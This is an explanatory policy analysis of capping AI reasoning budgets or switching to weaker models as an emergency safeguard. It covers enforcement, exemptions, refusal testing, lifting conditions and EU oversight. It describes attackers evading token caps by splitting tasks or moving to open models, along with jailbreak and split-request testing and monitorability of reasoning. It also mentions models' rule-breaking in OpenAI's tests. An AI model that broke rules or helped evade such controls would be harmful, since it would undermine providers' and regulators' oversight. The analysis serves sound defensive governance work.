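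Switching to an older model can be less safe in some ways. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, so an earlier Claude would be less resistant to such attacks. The older model may be easier to monitor, since Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

The strongest argument for a full switch to a weaker model is that no prompt can undo it. Someone who gets past a cap can use the strong model's full ability, but if customers have no access to the strong model, the most they can do is run the weaker one longer. Switching only when a classifier flags a request loses this advantage, because any dangerous request the classifier misses goes to the strong model. Anthropic says that breaking Fable 5's hacking safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

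### Which measure for which danger

Switching to a weaker model is better when the danger comes from knowledge or from a skill that needs little reasoning, such as giving expert advice on a pathogen, because a cap would leave that advice almost intact. But the provider has to check that the weaker model lacks the ability, since last year's model might give much the same help with gathering biological information.

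A task limit suits dangerous tasks that need a very long run, like AISI's simulated network attack. People with short requests keep the strong model, and the provider doesn't need spare servers.

A provider worried about the model's own conduct should pick the model with the better record, which may be the newer one. Judging by OpenAI's tests, switching from GPT-6 Astra back to GPT-5.6 Sol would probably increase rule-breaking.

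When the danger is confined to one subject and a classifier can recognise it, switching only the flagged requests to a weaker model disrupts customers least. In the first hours after discovering an unexpected danger, the provider may not have a classifier or know which subjects it should cover. It could then cap reasoning for all users at once while it finds servers for the weaker model or trains the classifier. Once the classifier works, the provider could keep a looser cap on the strong model for requests that aren't flagged.

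A full switch to a weaker model may also need a token limit, because a patient attacker could otherwise make up part of the lost capability by using more tokens. Suppose the strong model does a dangerous task with 1 million tokens and the weaker model has a tenth of the training compute. By the estimates above, the weaker model needs 14 to 25 million tokens to do as well. A limit of 5 million tokens per task would hold it to roughly what the strong model could do with 200,000 to 350,000.

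## How would a cap be set, enforced and lifted?

Providers have already lowered reasoning in deployed products, though to save time or computing capacity rather than for safety. The best documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the agent's default effort to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowance too quickly. Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 4 March, then changed it back on 7 April.

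According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort had been only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks in the company's own tests. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector that made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that a smaller group, people on the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), could not change the default.

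### What the Claude Code change shows about a cap

Anthropic could lower the effort with a simple technical change, because Claude Code sends an effort value to the model with each request. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the change because it first had to accept that it had made the wrong tradeoff. It published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after lowering the effort.

Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March but couldn't at first tell them apart from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. Two other faults made the problem harder to diagnose. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower the score on one evaluation by 3%.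 Each fault affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that many of Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the software from the public.

Small losses are also hard to detect. If a model solves 70% of tasks, a tester needs about 3,800 runs at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. Detecting a fall to 56% takes only about 180 runs per setting. A provider that imposes a cap should therefore postpone other product changes until it has measured the cap's effect. Otherwise, it won't know which change caused which complaint.

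Customers also had trouble proving the cause. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had started reading less code before editing it and making more mistakes. She blamed shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading some of the data because Anthropic had also stopped showing users the full reasoning.

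Anthropic had listed the change in its changelog and shown a pop-up, yet many users felt it had made the change quietly. Some suspected it was short of computing capacity, and the company denied weakening its models to cope with demand. A provider that imposes a cap for safety should expect the same suspicion, because the cap would also save it money.

The case provides little evidence about whether users could get around a cap or whether a cap would reduce harm. Most users could override the new default, and customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. A lower default mainly affects people who never change the setting, and an attacker would raise it. The Pro users who couldn't raise it faced something like a cap, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't report their experience separately.

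OpenAI had a shorter episode in July 2026, days after it released GPT-5.6. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026), it tested different reasoning levels, especially for groups of agents working together, and briefly reduced the model's reasoning before restoring it. The aim was to make customers' allowances last longer. This shows that a second large provider can lower reasoning in a live product and quickly raise it again, but too little is public to learn much more.

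### Measuring the model and choosing a limit

Suppose a provider learns, two weeks after a release, that its model can complete an entire attack on a company's network, like the one AISI simulates. It expects to need 14 days to train and test a classifier that recognises such attacks, and wants to cap the model's reasoning budget until the classifier is ready. The figures for this provider are invented unless a source is named.

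The provider has to decide whom it wants to stop before it chooses a cap. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model could do at most. The provider here assumes an attacker with five accounts and 14 days.

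It then tests the currently deployed model on dangerous and routine tasks, using several token limits per task. Results from an older model aren't a reliable guide, because newer models can do more with the same number of tokens.

| Limit per task | Full network attack | Long software projects | Short expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens (no cap) | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 30 million | 8% | 66% | 80% |
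| 10 million | 0 of 300 runs | 56% | 80% |
| 3 million | 0 of 300 runs | 42% | 80% |

The short questions don't help the provider choose a limit, since none of the limits affects them. For the software projects measured against the attack, selectivity is 0.74 at 30 million tokens, 0.80 at 10 million and 0.60 at 3 million. The provider chooses 10 million, where selectivity is highest, which also leaves a margin in case attackers have better agent software than the testers.

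Failing 300 times out of 300 doesn't prove that the attack is impossible. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of failed runs to get the highest success rate that the results still leave plausible, which here is 1%. If each account may use 20 million tokens a day, five accounts get 140 attempts in 14 days. The chance of at least one success could then be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.01)^140 ≈ 76%

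If all 3,000 test runs fail, the highest plausible success rate falls to 0.1% and the attacker's chance of success to about 13%. The extra testing doesn't make the attack harder, but it lets the provider check whether the limit is as good as it looks. At AISI's estimate of about $85 for 100 million tokens with a Claude model, each run at this limit would cost roughly $8.50, and all 3,000 about $25,000. Halving the account quota instead would only reduce the attacker's chance from 76% to 51%, and it would restrict every heavy user. All of these percentages overstate the attacker's chances on a real network, because they assume that attempts are independent and set off no alarms.

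### Enforcing the limit on tasks and accounts

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies twenty ways of governing models while they run. He found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count reasoning tokens for each request and enforce usage limits. He describes these limits as a means of "capability throttling" because a provider can change them without new infrastructure. He rates whether the technology is in commercial use and separately assesses how well it stands up to an adversary.

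Existing limits would need a lot of adjustment, however, because they restrict speed more than totals and vary widely between customers. Anthropic allows organisations on its lowest numbered tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while those on the fourth tier get 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. A large customer could therefore send as much text in one minute as the hypothetical provider allows for a whole task.

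The provider can firmly enforce the task limit only when it runs the agent. A customer who runs an agent on their own computer can stop at the daily quota, save the agent's notes and continue the next day, so an attack that needs 30 million tokens would take two days. The provider could require each call to include a task identifier and give calls without one a much smaller quota. That would stop careless evasion, but somebody could still start a new task with a summary of the old one. For customers who run their own agents, it would be safer to shrink the quota for unverified accounts and review those that use all of it every day.

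### Exemptions for vetted users

A cap hinders network defenders as well as attackers, so there is a case for exempting some defenders. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It gave access to a consortium that included Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and fix flaws before others had a comparable model, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026). Providers already vary reasoning by type of account. OpenAI gives free ChatGPT users the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna and lets paying users set the reasoning effort with a slider, The Decoder reports. But payment is not evidence of good intentions, so providers would need to check who customers are before exempting them.

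Suppose the provider has a million accounts and 2% of them run tasks longer than 10 million tokens, so the cap affects 20,000 accounts. The provider has already verified 5,000 of them through business contracts, and its staff can check another 500 a day. After 14 days it has exempted 12,000 accounts, and the other 8,000 are still waiting.

The exempt accounts could easily pose more risk than all the capped ones. If dishonest employees or stolen passwords compromise one exempt account in 10,000, then on average 1.2 of the 12,000 are compromised, and each can run the full model, which completes the attack in 40% of attempts.

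The provider could raise the limit for exempt users to 30 million tokens instead of removing it. That would cut the success rate per attempt to 8%, although a thief who made nine attempts would still have a better than even chance of success. The provider would also have to monitor exempt agents and give exemptions only to customers who show that they need them. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5, whose approved users had to accept much stricter terms, according to *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column in Business Standard.

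### Testing refusals and interrupted work

The capped model needs its own safety tests, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave far fewer safe responses at low reasoning effort than at high when harmful requests were split into pieces. The tests should include openly harmful requests, which shorter reasoning affects least, as well as requests split across long documents, jailbreak prompts and instructions planted in web pages.

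The results can rule out a cap even if it makes the model worse at the attack. Suppose limiting everyone to low effort would cut the model's success rate at the attack from 40% to 20%, but raise the share of disguised requests it complies with from 20% to 70%. An attacker's overall chance of success would then rise from 8% (0.2 × 0.4) to 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The task limit doesn't change the effort setting, so it should affect refusals much less, but the provider should check that too.

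Testing should also cover what happens to an honest agent that reaches the limit. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's database could leave the records in a worse state than before. A warning shortly before the limit would let the agent stop in a safe place. Software can send the warning without revealing the limit at the start, since knowing the limit then might change how the model plans its work.

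### Telling customers

Hiding the cap would be a mistake, as Anthropic found with its plan to weaken Claude Fable 5 without notice. The provider should publish the limit, the products it covers, how to apply for an exemption and what would end the cap. It can hold back details of the attack until the classifier is ready, since a precise account of the model's abilities would also interest attackers.

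Announcing a cap is not enough for customers who run agents unattended. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with a model notices a drop in quality immediately, whereas an automated system may not show it until several tasks later. The provider should also return a distinct error whenever the cap stops a task, so that the customer's software can flag the unfinished work.

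After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised that any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would go through broader tests, a trial period and a gradual rollout. These rules are sensible for ordinary updates but too slow for an emergency cap. A provider could avoid the delay by running the tests on each new model at several possible limits, and trying out the controls on a small share of traffic, before it needs a cap.

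### Where users go instead

Some attackers will switch to uncapped models. Goemans and colleagues warn that people with harmful aims may turn to open models, because extra inference compute narrows the gap with the best proprietary ones. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The provider should test the same attack with the best open models and with its own other models. If one of its own uncapped models completes the attack with a larger budget, the cap has to cover that model too.

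Legitimate customers can leave too. By July 2026, Anthropic had postponed Fable 5's removal from its subscription plans several times, and Willison (2026) thought the uncertainty alone was driving users to OpenAI. This is one well-informed programmer's impression, and he gave no figures to support it. Still, a provider has an interest in telling competitors with similar models about the danger, so that attackers can't just switch to another model and the first company to act doesn't lose customers for it.

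### Conditions for lifting the cap

The cap can end when another safeguard limits the attack at least as well. Suppose the classifier stops 99% of attack runs on the uncapped model. The model succeeds in 40% of runs without the classifier, so the attacker's chance of success per run is 0.4% (0.01 × 0.4). That is four times 0.1%, the highest success rate under the cap that was still plausible after the 3,000 test runs. The classifier would have to stop 99.75% of runs to match that limit.

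But a classifier also identifies the account, which a cap doesn't. If the provider closes each account the first time the classifier flags an attack, five accounts get about five attempts instead of 140, and the attacker's chance of success over the whole period is about 2%, compared with up to 13% under the cap. The provider can then justify lifting the cap with a classifier that is weaker per attempt, if new accounts are hard to open. It would still be sensible to raise the limit in stages, for example to 30 million tokens for a week before removing it, and to lower it again if investigators find attacks the classifier missed.

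The cap should also end if open models catch up, since by then it mostly prevents legitimate users from running their longest jobs. A review date keeps a temporary cap from becoming permanent because nobody revisits it. But the repeated postponements for Fable 5 suggest that customers become uneasy when dates keep moving, so the published conditions matter more than the date. If the provider replaces or updates the model before those conditions are met, it has to redo the measurements in the table.

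### Who could require or check a cap

No public law, safety framework or company incident plan seems to mention a limit on reasoning. The closest thing to a survey is Ansari's comparison of the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary code. All three base their thresholds on training compute and don't cover inference. The comparison leaves out companies' own plans, so it can't settle whether such a limit exists.

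The safety measures that companies announced in 2026 were not caps on reasoning budgets. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed a stage of pre-training and suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

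Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains why rules based on training compute fit this problem badly. The EU applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times the inference compute. Someone who needs only a few dangerous tasks done could afford such an increase. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version from March 2025, went further and argued that a rapid increase in the inference compute of deployed models would derail governance by thresholds. The later version keeps the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be heavily trained and because extra inference eventually stops helping.

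Ord suggests regulators judge models by their measured capabilities, assuming large inference budgets. He thinks the EU could do this under the AI Act, but California couldn't under SB 53. He notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties, already requires them to take inference compute into account. A regulator that follows this advice would assess a capped model at its full budget, unless the provider could show that the cap holds.

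Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget for one call, run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum, and keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request. Auditors would check the declared budget against signed technical specifications and reliable logs. Caparelli Piochi argues that regulators could add all three measures to the EU's Code of Practice without any research breakthrough.

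If a provider lowered its maximum in an emergency, an auditor could check the logs for calls above the new maximum. The tests would show what the model can still do at that level. For agents, the provider would also have to declare the total for a task.

All of this depends on the provider recording token counts honestly. Ansari points out that published capability tests also rely on the developer's own reporting. Some hardware can prove to outsiders which model produced an answer, but none of the four vendors offers this through its ordinary model service, and Ansari expects that to take two or three years. Meanwhile, an outsider could test the cap by opening a few ordinary accounts and running a harmless task that needs more tokens than the cap allows, which shouldn't finish if the cap is working.

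Governments can restrict a model after it is deployed. The US Department of Commerce reportedly told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who wasn't an American citizen. According to the Business Standard column, the order was impossible to carry out, partly because many of Anthropic's own staff aren't citizens. After negotiations, the department lifted the restriction on Fable 5, which has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners. The order limited who could use the models, not how much they could reason, but a provider could offer a reasoning cap as a safeguard in such a negotiation.

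The European Commission has had the clearest legal powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require measures to reduce risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also fine a provider just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A reasoning cap could plausibly count as a measure to reduce risk, although the Commission's list doesn't mention one.

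The Commission could also check a cap better than most outsiders. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it request any level of access that a provider's employees have, without technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. Its testers could therefore run the same model with and without the cap. They could also set a minimum speed, which matters for runs of 100 million tokens, and require the provider to turn off logs that would identify their requests. With those logs, a provider might enforce the cap only when it knew the Commission was testing.

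In urgent cases, the Commission can take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. But it needs both a risk of serious harm and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. An unexpected ability may not itself break the Act, but ignoring one might, because providers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce serious risks.

The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, and its AI Office may lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. In the first days of an emergency, the provider would probably have to impose the cap on its own and answer the Commission's questions afterwards.
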